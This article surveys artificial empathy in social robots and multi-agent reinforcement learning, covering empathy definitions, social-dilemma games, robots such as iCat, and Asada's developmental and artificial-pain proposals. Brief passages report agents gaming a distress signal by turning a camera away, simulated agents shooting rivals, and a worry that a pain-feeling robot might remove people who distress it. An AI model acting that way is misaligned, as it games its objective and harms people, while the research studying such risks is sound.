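# Artificial empathy in social robots and multi-agent reinforcement learning

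## What empathy means for a machine, and how learning agents are trained

Artificial empathy is the attempt to give robots and software agents some counterpart of the human capacity to recognise, share and respond to what others feel. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) traces the work on machines with a face or a body back to the early 1990s, when engineers began to build systems that responded to people with expressions, gestures and tones of voice. Another line of work developed in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where simulated agents learn by trial and error in a shared world and researchers observe whether they come to help each other. Researchers in both fields call their machines empathic, but the behaviour they describe can differ widely. One machine may lower its head when a child cries, while another may hand food to a hungry partner. Whether either machine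 learned concern for others in training or had it built in by design depends largely on how concern is defined.

### Kinds of empathy

The psychologist Edward Titchener brought the word "empathy" into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Psychologists later broadened its meaning considerably. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* entry, one definition from 1969 covered any emotional reaction to another's emotion, including gloating over someone's misfortune. Researchers have drawn finer distinctions since the 1980s, and a single unpleasant scene can illustrate the ones that matter for machines.

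Cognitive empathy is estimating another's state, whether or not the estimate moves anyone to help. A torturer uses it when he tells from a prisoner's breathing that the pain is near its worst and times his questions accordingly. Emotional display is showing the outward signs of a feeling, with or without the feeling itself, as when the torturer murmurs that he is sorry. Emotional contagion is catching another's feeling, as people catch panic in a crowd. A new guard down the corridor who hears the screams may grow frightened without quite knowing why. Affective empathy is suffering at another's distress while knowing that the distress is theirs, as a guard inside the room might when he sees the prisoner's pain. Care is a disposition to act for another's welfare that persists when helping brings no other gain. Among these examples, only a guard who loosens the straps at night, when nobody will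 find out and the prisoner can do nothing for him in return, would clearly show care.

A good poker player, for example, estimates what the other players hope and fear, and uses the estimate to win their money.

There is evidence that cognitive and affective empathy are distinct in humans. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, reports that people with psychopathy can work out what others think but have a reduced tendency to share their feelings, and that across individuals there is no significant correlation between skill at one and skill at the other. However, *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a meta-analysis of empathy in narcissistic, Machiavellian and psychopathic personalities, notes a debate over whether the distinction is meaningful. The dispute matters less for machines, since an engineer can build in an emotion detector and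 leave out everything else. Lim and Yalçin observe that most artificial systems focus on how a machine expresses empathy rather than whether it feels anything.

Under Singer's definition, affective empathy differs from emotional contagion because the empathizer knows that the feeling came from somebody else. A robot whose own distress reading rises with its partner's meets a loose description of affective empathy, but it meets this stricter definition only if it also keeps track of whose distress it is.

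Empathy is also distinct from care. The guard in the room can end his own suffering by walking out. Psychologists call this kind of self-centred reaction personal distress, and Singer notes that it often leads people to withdraw. Sympathy may need no shared feeling, since a detached recognition of someone's need might be enough, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Similarly, if a partner's distress lowers an artificial agent's score, training will favour the easiest way to reduce the distress signal, which might be helping the partner or turning the camera away so that it no longer picks up the distress.

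All of these are states or dispositions, but experimenters record prosocial behaviour, which is behaviour that benefits others whatever its motive. Much of it may be instrumental cooperation, where the agent helps because helping raises its own reward later.

### Reward, policy and return

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to maximise the sum of its rewards. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, a number that the designer's program computes, such as 1 for an apple and 0 for everything else. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that turns an observation *o* into a probability for each possible action *a*, written π(*a* | *o*). Early choices are close to random. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) had their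 agents act entirely at random at the start and one time in ten at the end, because an agent that never tries an action can't learn what reward it brings.

The quantity to maximise is the return, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.99, the default that Leibo and colleagues chose, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now. Cooperation tends to reduce an agent's reward at first, and any gain comes much later. A low γ can therefore make cooperation not worthwhile for an agent, even when it would increase its total reward before discounting.

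Most learning agents are trained with one of two families of algorithm, Q-learning or policy-gradient methods. In Q-learning, the agent estimates the return that would follow each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable when the return that followed it was higher than expected. Many of these methods use a second network, the critic, to estimate the expected return. The difference between the actual and expected return is the action's advantage. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, train their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. Neither family of algorithm includes motives, so when researchers call an agent selfish, they mean that its reward depends only on what happens to that agent.

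When several agents share an environment, the setting becomes a Markov game. Each agent has its own observations, actions and rewards, and the next state depends on all of their actions. Most experiments use independent learners, where each agent improves its own policy and treats the others as part of its environment. Because the others are also learning, that environment keeps changing, and a policy that worked at one stage of training may fail at the next.

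Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, argue that giving every agent the group's total reward is an ineffective way to remove the conflict, because an agent then collects the reward whether or not it contributes (the "lazy agent" problem). Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, add that a shared reward scales badly to large populations and that parties with their own interests may not adopt it.

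### Social dilemmas that unfold over time

In the classic social dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T, for temptation, and the cooperator gets S, for sucker. The game is a dilemma when R exceeds both P and S, when 2R exceeds T + S (so that steady cooperation yields more than taking turns exploiting each other), and when players have a reason to defect, which may be greed (T > R), fear (P > S), or both.

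Real dilemmas, such as overfishing a lake, usually involve many actions, so Leibo and colleagues apply the labels "cooperate" and "defect" to whole policies instead of single actions. They play cooperative and defecting policies against each other, enter the resulting returns in the two-by-two table and check the same inequalities. A Markov game that satisfies them is a sequential social dilemma, in which selfish play can benefit or protect an individual, but everyone does worse if everyone plays selfishly.

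For larger groups, Hughes and colleagues replaced the table with two curves, which show what a player would earn by cooperating or by defecting, given how many of the others cooperate. To draw the curves, they stopped some agents from picking apples where apples were scarce in one game, and took away some agents' ability to clean in another.

Three games recur in this research.

Yang and colleagues devised **Escape Room**, a game for N agents in which a door opens only if M of them pull a lever. An agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the open door and a penalty of 1 for moving to the lever. In the version that Mohamed and colleagues use, each agent chooses at every step to stay put, pull the lever or stand at the door. The door opens only if at least half the agents pull in the same step, and an episode (one play of the game from start to reset) lasts at most five steps. With five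 agents, the group does best when three accept the penalty for pulling the lever so that the other two can leave, which gives a total of 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. If all five pull, nobody is at the door and the group loses 5.

In Clean Up, agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat in an orchard. Waste builds up in a river elsewhere on the map, slowing the apples' growth and stopping it past a certain level. Hughes and colleagues start each episode just past that level, so no agent can eat until at least one has cleaned the river, which earns no reward. Once a few agents are cleaning, any other agent earns more by staying in the orchard.

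**Commons Harvest.** Here too an apple is worth 1, and the danger is that agents eat too many. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues introduced the game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). Regrowth depends on how many uneaten apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare stays bare until the episode ends. In the standard version described in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), seven agents share six patches, and one surviving apple is enough for a patch to recover in time. Agents also carry a beam, and in the original game a hit removes the target for 25 steps. In Mohamed and colleagues' version, a hit instead subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's.

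The games differ in how much a selfish agent can gain by helping, and this affects how strongly a helpful act suggests that the agent is not selfish. An agent that pulls the lever in Escape Room earns nothing from it, because the reward of 10 goes to whoever is at the door. Even if its partner pulled the lever in the next game, ordinary reinforcement learning would give the first agent's act no credit for that, since, as Yang and colleagues point out, it optimises reward within one episode. In Clean Up, an agent that cleans can later go to the orchard and eat. In Commons Harvest, restraint may be self-interested, since Perolat and colleagues found that an agent alone on the map learned to harvest sustainably. When a group of the same learners shared the map, they had become so efficient after about 900 episodes that they emptied the patches, and at the low point they collected less than half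 as many apples as when they moved at random. Harvests later recovered because the agents learned to shoot one another, which reduced the number harvesting.

### How another's welfare can reach an agent

Another's welfare can affect what an agent does because the agent observes it, because the agent's reward includes it, or because it has later consequences for the agent.

Letting an agent observe a partner's internal state gives its policy more information but does not change the reward that training maximises. Suppose a designer adds a partner's hunger to an agent's inputs. If that hunger does not affect the agent's reward, training gives the agent no reason to respond to it. If hungry partners happen to be slow, the agent may learn to use their hunger to its own advantage by beating them to the food. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, compared agents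 that could observe a partner's internal state with agents whose own internal state changed with the partner's. In their three simple environments, helping arose only with the coupling.

Adding a term to the reward changes the agent's goal. Most simply, the agent maximises its own reward plus *w* times its partner's, where *w* is the other-regarding weight. Coupled bodies have a similar effect indirectly, because the partner's hunger raises the agent's own hunger, which affects its reward. Mohamed and colleagues describe two tasks, estimating how the other is doing and deciding what to do with the estimate. Many earlier systems skipped the first because the simulator gave each agent its neighbours' exact rewards, which people cannot observe in one another. An agent with a large *w* that cannot observe its partner will help clumsily or not at all.

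Later consequences need no such term. The partner returns the favour, the cleaned river feeds the cleaner, and the reward stays entirely selfish throughout.

### The same help for different reasons

Suppose that helping lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. Game theorists call this a donation game, and *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) sets out its logic. If both players help, each gets 2. If neither helps, each gets 0. If only one helps, the helper gets −1 and the other gets 3. These payoffs satisfy all the inequalities above, with greed and fear both present, so in a single round a selfish player does best by refusing to help. When the game is repeated with a partner who copies the player's previous move, helping becomes the better policy.

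Now compare two agents. One has an other-regarding weight *w* and expects nothing back. Helping is worth −1 + 3*w* to it, so it helps when *w* is above 1/3. The other is selfish, but with probability *p* its partner will repay it with a benefit of 3. Helping is worth −1 + 3*p*, so it helps when *p* is above 1/3. Set both numbers to 0.5 and each agent values the act at exactly 0.5. An observer could watch them for a thousand rounds and see no difference. (Delay makes the selfish agent harder to satisfy. If repayment comes 100 steps later and γ is 0.99, *p* has to exceed about 0.91.)

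The two agents behave differently in the last round, when help can no longer be returned. The selfish agent refuses because it would lose 1 by helping, while the other agent helps because it still values helping at 0.5.

The test works only if the agent can perceive that the round is the last and its training included such rounds. Otherwise, it may keep helping because it never learned to stop. The test can also miss weak care. For example, an agent with *w* = 0.2 might have a partner that returns help with probability 0.2 and loses 1 when it does. If the agent gives that loss the same weight, helping is worth −1 + 0.6 + 0.2 × (3 − 0.2) = 0.16, so the agent helps. In the last round, the value drops to −0.4 and the agent stops, even though it gives its partner's welfare some weight. With these payoffs, the test detects only weights above 1/3.

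### "Emerges" and "built in"

Passing the test would not show where the weight came from. Papers in this field use "emerge" broadly. Leibo and colleagues ask what social effects emerge when agents follow a given learning rule, and find that conflict is one of them. Yoshida and Man describe the emergence of prosocial behaviour in agents whose distress they had linked. The word fits the behaviour, which the agents had to discover, but Yoshida and Man had built in the reason to help before training began.

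"Emergent" can describe behaviour or care. A behaviour is emergent when agents learn it without the designer specifying it. Care is emergent only when training produces a disposition to help that persists after any prospect of gain is gone, and when neither the agent's reward nor its body was linked to another's welfare at the start. If the designer supplied that link, the care is built in, even if the agent finds inventive ways to help.

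Designers can encourage concern for others through an agent's reward, its body or its training environment. The reward is the most visible of these; Hughes and colleagues, for instance, penalise an agent for earning more or less than its neighbours. Designers can also work through the body, by linking one agent's hunger to another's. The training environment has a less obvious influence, because it determines which agents meet, how often, and how they can retaliate. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam that agents could use against each other in a simulated commons, the agents learned much less sustainable policies, even though the reward function had not changed.

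The designer's influence is easiest to overlook in the selection process. A designer who trains many populations and keeps those whose members all fare well has built a preference for the group into the procedure, even if no agent's reward includes the others' welfare. A milder version is routine. Mohamed and colleagues tuned the weights in their agents' social terms by trying many settings and keeping the ones that scored best, once on the group's total return and once on a measure that also favours an even split. An environment or a selection rule may produce real care, as evolution presumably did in animals. Saying that care emerged then describes the agents, but the designer still set the conditions that favoured it.

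## Social robots: displaying empathy and developing it in stages

For most social robots, engineers decide which emotions the robot will detect in a person and how it will respond, so whatever empathy it has is built in from the start. Some roboticists considered this inauthentic and tried to have robots acquire empathy in stages, much as a child does.

### How a robot displays empathy

A robot that displays empathy repeatedly senses a person's emotion, chooses a response and expresses it. Lim and Yalçin call the part of the program that chooses the response the behaviour controller. They argue that the level of a machine's empathy depends more on how it gets from perception to expression than on the expression itself.

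Sensing starts with a camera, a microphone or sensors on the body. Software turns their signals into an estimate of the person's emotion, which may be a name or two numbers, valence (how pleasant the feeling is) and arousal (how excited the person is). The robot then responds with its face, voice or posture.

The step between detecting a person's emotion and responding to it can be very simple. In 2005 Prendinger and Ishizuka built the Empathic Companion, an animated character that supports a person through a simulated job interview and estimates their valence and arousal from the body's electrical signals. The character shows sympathy if the person is tense and unhappy, encourages them if they are not aroused, and congratulates them if they are excited and pleased. According to the survey *Empathy in Virtual Agents and Robots* by Paiva, Leite and colleagues (2017), people were significantly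 less stressed when an interview question came up with this character than with a version that offered no support.

A designer can also have the program learn its responses from examples. McQuiggan and colleagues did this with CARE, a system for characters in a virtual training world. Users rated each character's empathic reaction on a four-point scale, and the program built its model from the good examples. It therefore learned which reactions people approve of, which may not be the ones that help them most. Large language models have taken learning much further. Lim and Yalçin describe a shift from hand-built controllers to networks that go straight from input to response and produce convincing empathic text, but give the designer less control. Robots' faces and bodies also tend to lag behind a conversation because processing takes too long.

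More elaborate controllers follow theories of human empathy. Paiva and colleagues separate the mechanism that produces an empathic emotion from the modulation that sets its strength. The mechanism might copy the person's expression or infer from the situation how the person must feel. Modulation matters because people do not respond equally to everyone. Two neuroscientists cited in the survey point out that people would be in constant emotional turmoil if they did. Rodrigues and colleagues built both parts into a set of virtual characters. Each character reads another's visible emotion, imagines itself in the other's situation and combines the two results. It then adjusts the strength of its response for its own mood and for its attachment to the other, which the designers chose. Most systems in the survey have no such adjustment, and most of their responses work only in the setting they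 were written for.

### Playing chess with iCat

Leite and colleagues ran one of the few studies in which people met an empathic robot repeatedly. Their robot, iCat, which has a movable cat's face, played chess with children. After each of the child's moves, a classifier (a program trained to sort examples into categories) estimated the probability that the child's feeling was positive, negative or neutral. The robot then made a face that depended on this estimate and the state of the game. If the child's feeling was negative enough to cross a set threshold, the robot also offered support.

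The same group of children played against iCat five times over five weeks. They rated its social presence (the sense of being with somebody), how engaging and helpful it was, and how much it made them feel valued. Their ratings at the end were similar to those at the start, whereas ratings had declined in an earlier long-term study without the empathic program. Interviews and video suggested that the children felt supported by iCat much as they would by their peers, and that they became more aware over time that their actions affected its behaviour.

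Stable ratings are encouraging, because a new toy usually loses its appeal. However, the comparison spans two separate studies, so the empathic program may not be the only cause of the difference.

In a second experiment by Leite and colleagues, iCat watched two people play each other, acting as one player's companion and the other's opponent. This version inferred how a player felt by evaluating the board from that player's side, without reading faces. It encouraged its companion warmly and gave the opponent mostly factual comments. Companions found it friendlier than opponents did.

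An experiment by Cramer and colleagues suggests that people's trust in a robot depends partly on whether its empathy suits the situation. Participants watched a four-minute video of an actor playing a cooperative game with iCat, a robot whose empathic remarks and expressions either matched what was happening or did not. Those who saw the mismatched version trusted the robot less. The right response also depends on the setting. When Becker and colleagues had MAX, a virtual card player, show feelings that matched its human opponent's, the opponents became more stressed. Lim and Yalçin add that people found it odd when MAX cheered for a human who was beating it, although a MAX with no emotions irritated them most.

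### What the ratings measure

In all of these experiments, the researchers measured how people reacted to the machine. Paiva and colleagues acknowledge that what can be measured in a robot is "perceived empathy". The standard empathy test for humans is a self-report questionnaire, which has no counterpart for machines, so the European project EMOTE rewrote it for users to answer on the robot's behalf. Its 14 items include whether the robot is soft-hearted and whether it is often touched by things it sees. When Paiva and colleagues published their survey, EMOTE had not yet validated the questionnaire. Most other researchers ask about related qualities, such as friendliness or believability, and nobody has established how closely these correspond to empathy.

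People readily attribute feelings to machines. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed participants videos of a person choking, beating and dropping Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur. The viewers reported more pity and felt worse than when they saw somebody treat Pleo kindly. Spending ten minutes with the toy beforehand made no difference. If whimpering can make people sympathize with a toy, similar cues can presumably make a robot seem to sympathize with them.

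In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), the psychologists C. Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger describe chatbot experiments in which people rated empathic messages from an AI above messages from humans, and usually above those of trained crisis responders. The same people still preferred to receive empathy from a human. They also thought the AI had put more effort into its messages, although writing a kind message takes an AI no emotional effort. Wenger is unsure whether they really perceived effort or answered as if the AI were a person, but in either case the effort ratings reflect how readers responded to the messages rather than how much effort the AI made.

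For someone designing a tutor or a counselling program, perceived empathy may be the right thing to measure. If interviewees are calmer and children stay engaged, the program is working. Testing whether a robot cares, however, requires a situation in which helping interferes with the helper's own goals. When iCat encourages a child, this doesn't conflict with any goal of its own. Suppose an engineer gave it one, such as winning quickly, and comforting the child slowed it down. A scripted iCat would stop to comfort the child only if its script put comfort first. The engineer could predict the result by reading the program, so the experiment would reveal nothing about the robot that its designer hadn't decided.

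Few researchers have gone beyond making machines display empathy to making them act on it. Boukricha and colleagues let a virtual human's degree of empathy affect how it helped a person build a tower, but Paiva and colleagues found little work on what a machine might do to relieve someone's distress.

### Does an empathic robot need an inner life?

Some critics object to robots displaying empathy, however well it works. Lim and Yalçin suggest that if a robot says it is sorry about your bad day, you might well ask whether it really feels sorry. Faking an emotion can be a form of manipulation between people, and the sociologist Sherry Turkle has strongly opposed machines that put up an emotional façade. A machine that follows rules to produce the right words may feel nothing, just as the person in the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment may follow rules for manipulating Chinese symbols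 without understanding Chinese.

Damiano and Dumouchel (2020), in *Emotions in Relation*, believe this objection rests on a mistaken picture of emotion. They distinguish two older approaches to emotional robots. In internal robotics, engineers try to reproduce the system that generates emotions in humans or animals, which has proved extremely difficult. In external robotics, engineers build only the outward expression, which users tend to find unconvincing. A newer approach, the affective loop, focuses on the exchange between robot and person. For example, a robot might droop when a child frowns, then perk up when the child softens in response. Each expression changes the next, and the aim is to keep the person involved.

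Damiano and Dumouchel take this exchange as a model for emotion in general. On their account, people use emotional expression to settle, mostly without noticing, how they are disposed to act towards each other. An emotion is a moment that stands out in this process, such as a sudden reversal. It belongs to an individual only in the way that being taller does, since John can only be taller than someone else. They had already argued for a relational view of emotion with Lehmann (2015), in *Towards Human–Robot Affective Co-evolution Overcoming Oppositions in Constructing Emotions and Empathy*.

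Damiano and Dumouchel argue that people can have a genuine, if limited, relationship with a robot. The obvious objection is that robots are puppets, and that a robot can no more return a child's love than a doll can, even if it has motors. The two accept that robots are objects and that their makers borrow from puppetry. But they claim that a robot, unlike a doll, can take part in the back-and-forth by which two parties adjust their dispositions to each other, and they consider this enough to make the relationship genuine.

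Damiano and Dumouchel acknowledge that much depends on how emotion is defined. A model of emotion can reproduce the behaviour of a natural system, its underlying organisation, or both. Existing robots reproduce almost none of this organisation if emotions are private events inside an individual, but if emotions arise in coordination between agents, the organisation is the exchange itself, and many robots already reproduce part of it. Damiano and Dumouchel admit that their concept departs from everyday usage and regard this as a strength. They also conclude that people should judge emotional robots case by case instead of condemning them all as deceptive.

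Their argument is a fair answer to the charge that human–robot relationships are empty, but it does not show that robots care about people. A confidence trickster also coordinates well with his victim. Each responds to the other's smiles and hesitations, and the victim's disposition changes, but the trickster gives no weight to the victim's welfare. Proving that a robot has an inner life would not show that it cares either, because a robot that suffered when a child cried might simply leave. Experimenters could look for care in what robots do without first settling whether robots feel anything.

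### Asada's alternative to scripting

Lim has proposed that authenticity also depends on how a thing came to be. Even a theme-park castle with all the right towers would be more convincing if craftsmen had built it by the old methods. A robot's empathy might likewise seem more authentic if it developed as human empathy does.

Minoru Asada, a roboticist at Osaka University, has pursued this idea for years. In *Why Not Artificial Sympathy?* (2012), Asada, Nagai and Ishihara criticised two pioneering Japanese robots, WAMOEBA and WE-4RII, because their designers had specified almost all of their behaviour, which left the robots little room to learn to share a human's feelings. WAMOEBA expressed emotions that its designers had tied to self-preservation and simulated hormones, and WE-4RII had a very expressive face and body.

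The three roboticists used the example of a doctor to illustrate what was missing. A doctor can infer a patient's distress from knowledge and experience, then operate to relieve it. When the patient is the doctor's own child, the doctor feels the distress directly, and operating becomes hard. They called the inference "empathy" and the direct sharing "sympathy", which correspond roughly to cognitive and affective empathy. Machines were already good at inference by if-then rules, so the roboticists proposed to work on sharing and to leave as much as possible to learning. They did not address a problem raised by their own example, that sharing a patient's distress can make it harder to help.

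Asada (2014), in *Towards Artificial Empathy*, turned the proposal into a programme called affective developmental robotics. Researchers simulate a hypothesis about how feelings develop in infants, test it with robots, people or animals, and revise it. Asada's sequence of development runs from motor mimicry and emotional contagion through affective and cognitive empathy to sympathy, then to envy and schadenfreude. An agent moves through these stages as it gets better at distinguishing itself from others and controlling its own emotions. Asada wrote that no computational model of the whole sequence existed yet, and offered separate work as partial models of particular stages.

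### Mimicry, contagion and the self

The sequence begins with physical imitation. Asada suggests that copying someone's movements can bring on the feeling that goes with them. In monkeys, some brain cells, known as mirror neurons, are active both when the animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. A similar system in humans may link seeing with doing. Researchers disagree about how much these cells explain in humans, and Asada and colleagues warned in 2012 against expecting too much of them.

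Asada illustrates emotional contagion with an experiment in which a mouse watched another mouse receive electric shocks while a tone sounded. The observer later froze when it heard the tone, although it had never been shocked itself.

The closest foundation for this stage was a simulation without emotions. Mori and Kuniyoshi modelled a fetus and a newborn with 198 muscles, driven by 198 oscillators representing nerve circuits, and placed the body in a simulated womb or on a flat surface under gravity. They specified the body, the oscillators and the surroundings, and expected ordered movement to arise from the interaction of all three. Asada hoped that a body like this could later synchronize with other bodies. Riek and colleagues built a robotic chimpanzee head that mimicked users' mouth and head movements, and most users found the interaction more satisfying than with a head that did not.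 But the designers had programmed the copying, and the head had no internal emotion that the movement could trigger.

An agent that picks up emotions from others still has to learn which emotions are its own and which are theirs. Asada describes how a sense of self could develop from synchronisation. An infant first synchronises with objects, for instance by banging or shaking them. It then takes turns with a caregiver, holding back while the other acts, so that the two are half a cycle apart. Later it can leave one partner and join another, or pretend that a block is a telephone. At each step the infant gains more control over when to synchronise and with whom.

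Nagai, Kawai and Asada tested one part of this account with a robot whose eyesight improved as it learned. At first its vision was so blurred that its own arm movements and another's looked alike, and it linked both to the same motor commands. As its vision sharpened, the robot began to tell its own actions from other people's, but it kept the early links. Each command was therefore connected to the sight of both its own action and someone else's, which allowed it to imitate. The researchers set the schedule on which its vision improved, but the robot itself discovered the difference between self and other, though only for movements. Asada classes the result as the development of imitation, which might support empathy later.

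### Learning feelings from a caregiver's face

An older experiment comes closest to developing an emotional response. *Mapping Facial Expression to Internal States Based on Intuitive Parenting* (Watanabe, Ogino and Asada, 2007) starts from the observation that parents mirror their babies. When a baby smiles, the parent smiles back, usually in an exaggerated way, and when it looks miserable, the parent makes a sad face. The baby cannot see its own face, but it sees an expression that matches what it is feeling.

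Watanabe and colleagues gave a robot an internal emotional state that changed in response to outside events, and a face that showed the state. A human caregiver watched the robot and mirrored or exaggerated its expression. The robot then linked what it saw to its current state by Hebbian learning, in which a connection between two things grows when both are active together. In the simplest version of the rule, the change in a connection is

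Δw = ηxy

where *x* is the activity of a visual feature (an upturned mouth, say), *y* is the activity of an internal state and η sets the speed of learning. If η is 0.1 and both activities are 1 each time the caregiver returns a happy robot's smile, ten smiles raise the connection from 0 to 1. A feature that never appears while the robot is happy gains no connection to happiness.

After training, the process could run in reverse. A person's expression activated the associated internal state in the robot, and the robot's face showed that state. The response was learned in the sense that nobody had given the robot a table matching human expressions to feelings.

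The designers nonetheless chose the learning rule and took the robot's range of internal states and expressions from psychological research. The caregiver supplied the rest by faithfully mirroring the robot's expressions, which created the correlation the robot learned. Under the same rule, a caregiver who smiled whenever the robot was distressed would teach it to become distressed at smiles.

Asada regards the process as a transition from emotional contagion to affective empathy. That reading is generous, because the learned connection that changes the robot's state when it sees a sad face does not record that the sadness belongs to someone else. Asada adds that distinction only in a sketch of how a brain might implement the model. The robot had learned to respond to a sad face with a sad face, but nothing in its program made it look for ways to cheer the person up.

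Other groups have extended learning of this kind to things that are good or bad for the robot. Cynthia Breazeal's group taught a robot called Leonardo that a Cookie Monster toy was bad and a Big Bird toy was good, partly through the tones adults use with infants. Lim and Okuno built a robot that mirrored people and had physical states of its own, with a central unit modelled on the insula, a brain region that relates the body's condition to feelings. Its caregivers spoke to it in tones of praise, prohibition, comfort and appeals for attention. Lim and Yalçin still describe it as a basic version and say that fuller emotional development would take extensive learning from the ground up. Paiva and colleagues made a similar criticism in 2017, finding that developmental models need a lot of data and training and still have trouble with the higher processes.

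### Taking another's view, and feeling something different

The higher processes begin with cognitive empathy, which requires taking another's point of view. At 24 months, but not at 18, children understand that another person may see something different from what they see. An engineer can solve this problem geometrically by measuring everyone's position and computing each line of sight, but Asada doubts that toddlers do anything so precise. He suggests that children gather many views of what they know to be the same goal as they reach for toys, sometimes with help from an adult behind them or across the table.

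Roboticists have built parts of this. Yoshikawa, Asada and Hosoda trained a neural network to recover a demonstrator's view of a scene so that a robot could imitate the demonstrator. In work by Takahashi and colleagues, an observer first learned how valuable different situations were to itself. It could then recognise what a demonstrator was doing from the way those values rose during the action, an early case of an agent using itself as a model of others. The researchers supplied the tasks and goals. These systems estimate what another agent sees or wants, but not what it feels.

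In sympathy and compassion, as Asada uses the words, an agent understands another's distress without ending up in the same state. It first synchronises with the other's emotion and then shifts its own to something different, such as concern. This requires a new ability, to stop synchronising. This ability might help a doctor whose own child is on the operating table.

Asada adds a further stage, the ability to observe oneself as if from outside. His example is listening to sad music, when one part of the listener recognises the sadness while another feels pleasure. His evidence for both sympathy and this kind of self-observation comes from psychology and brain research. He describes no robot that does either, and both remained proposals.

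### Envy and schadenfreude

Asada places envy, which is displeasure at another's good fortune, and schadenfreude, which is pleasure at another's misfortune, at the most advanced stage of the sequence. He does so because they depend on all the earlier stages. To gloat over a rival's defeat, an agent must notice that the rival is miserable and know that the misery is not its own. According to Asada, the agent first shares the rival's feeling, and then its own emotion reverses because the rival belongs to a different group.

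Suppose an agent's own feeling is *k* times *e*, where *e* is a companion's feeling, from −1 for misery to +1 for joy. If *k* is 0.5 and the companion's feeling is −0.8, the agent's feeling is −0.4, and it would feel better if the companion did. If *k* is −0.5 instead, the same misery gives the agent +0.4, and its feeling would fall to −0.4 if the companion's rose to +0.8. If training rewards the agent for feeling good, the first agent has a reason to help and the second has a reason to do harm. Both use the same estimate of the companion's feelings, so improving that estimate would make the second agent better at harming as well as making the first better at helping.

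In Asada's account, whether an agent shares another's emotion or feels the opposite depends on group membership. Members of a group share feelings as if the group were an extended self, but they may develop hostile emotions towards a competing group. No robot that he reviews has developed envy or schadenfreude, which he treats as a stage still to be modelled. A brain-imaging study partly supports his account. It found that envy correlated with activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region to which Asada also assigns a role in sharing a caregiver's emotion.

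A scripted robot could do this much sooner. In the two-player chess experiment, iCat already inferred how each player felt from the board, and a setting specified which player was its companion. The researchers had it treat the opponent neutrally, but they could have made it gloat over the opponent's blunders just by changing its comments.

Developing empathy in stages therefore does not by itself make a robot kind. A robot could pass through all of Asada's stages and end up sympathetic to its own group and spiteful to everyone else, as people sometimes do. Which people it counted as its own group would depend on who raised it and whom it had to compete with, and the designer would influence both.

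### Artificial pain

In the caregiver experiment, the robot's distress was a position in a space of emotions that psychologists had mapped and engineers had built into the robot. One can fairly ask why such a state should count as distress. Asada and colleagues raised this problem in 2012, when they named a concept of pain as a future goal. The concept would go beyond receiving a signal and include some understanding of what pain means.

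Seven years later, Asada's *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind* (2019) proposed, as a working hypothesis, that a nervous system for pain is a key component in giving robots conscious minds. In *Artificial Pain*, a workshop version of the proposal, Asada describes a development that runs from pain through empathy to morality and ethics. A mirror system would help the robot form a concept of itself and of others, and its own capacity for pain would lead it to recognise pain in others.

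Only the beginning of this has been built in hardware. Asada has reported on soft artificial skin whose sensors can distinguish a gentle touch from a painful thump, and on a robot that signals emotions in response. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, whose theory ties feelings to the regulation of the body, compared this work to a robot that smiles when spoken to. In his view, it lets a machine communicate with people, which is different from computing any kind of internal experience.

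The later steps remain hypotheses. In *The Making of Imago Hominis* (*The New Bioethics*, 2022), Zishang Yue objects that Asada presents no empirical evidence either that a robot with such a nervous system would feel pain or that it would become aware of the suffering of others. The second claim also doesn't follow from the first, which is as important as the lack of evidence. A robot that felt pain would have a reason to protect itself, but another's pain would matter to it only if something connected that pain to its own. The designer would then have to decide how strong the connection should be, or leave it to a training process that might produce indifference or schadenfreude.

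Lim and Yalçin question whether anyone should build a robot that can feel pain. Building one might amount to inflicting pain on it, and the benefit would have to justify the harm. They also worry that a robot that wants to reduce its own pain has something like a survival instinct and might try to remove whatever is causing the pain, including people if hearing their troubles makes it suffer.

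## Agents that share another's bodily need

Asada's work starts from a single sensation, pain, whereas *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, by the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019), starts from the whole body. Living things survive by homeostasis, which keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within the range that life allows. Man and Damasio regard feelings as the mental expression of how well that regulation is going. Today's machines pursue goals that somebody else chose. Man and Damasio argue that a machine that had to keep its own body in working order would have a goal of its own and a way to judge whether its actions were good or bad for it. They propose using soft robotics to build such bodies, and hope to find conditions under which a machine might care about what it does.

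A machine with bodily needs might look after only itself, as might a robot that feels pain. In *Preventing antisocial robots*, Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, argue that work on artificial empathy promotes sociopathic behaviour because it has concentrated on reading emotions and performing sympathy and has overlooked affect. They propose AI that is both vulnerable and fully empathic. Damasio tells Crable in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that an empathic AI must plan and behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

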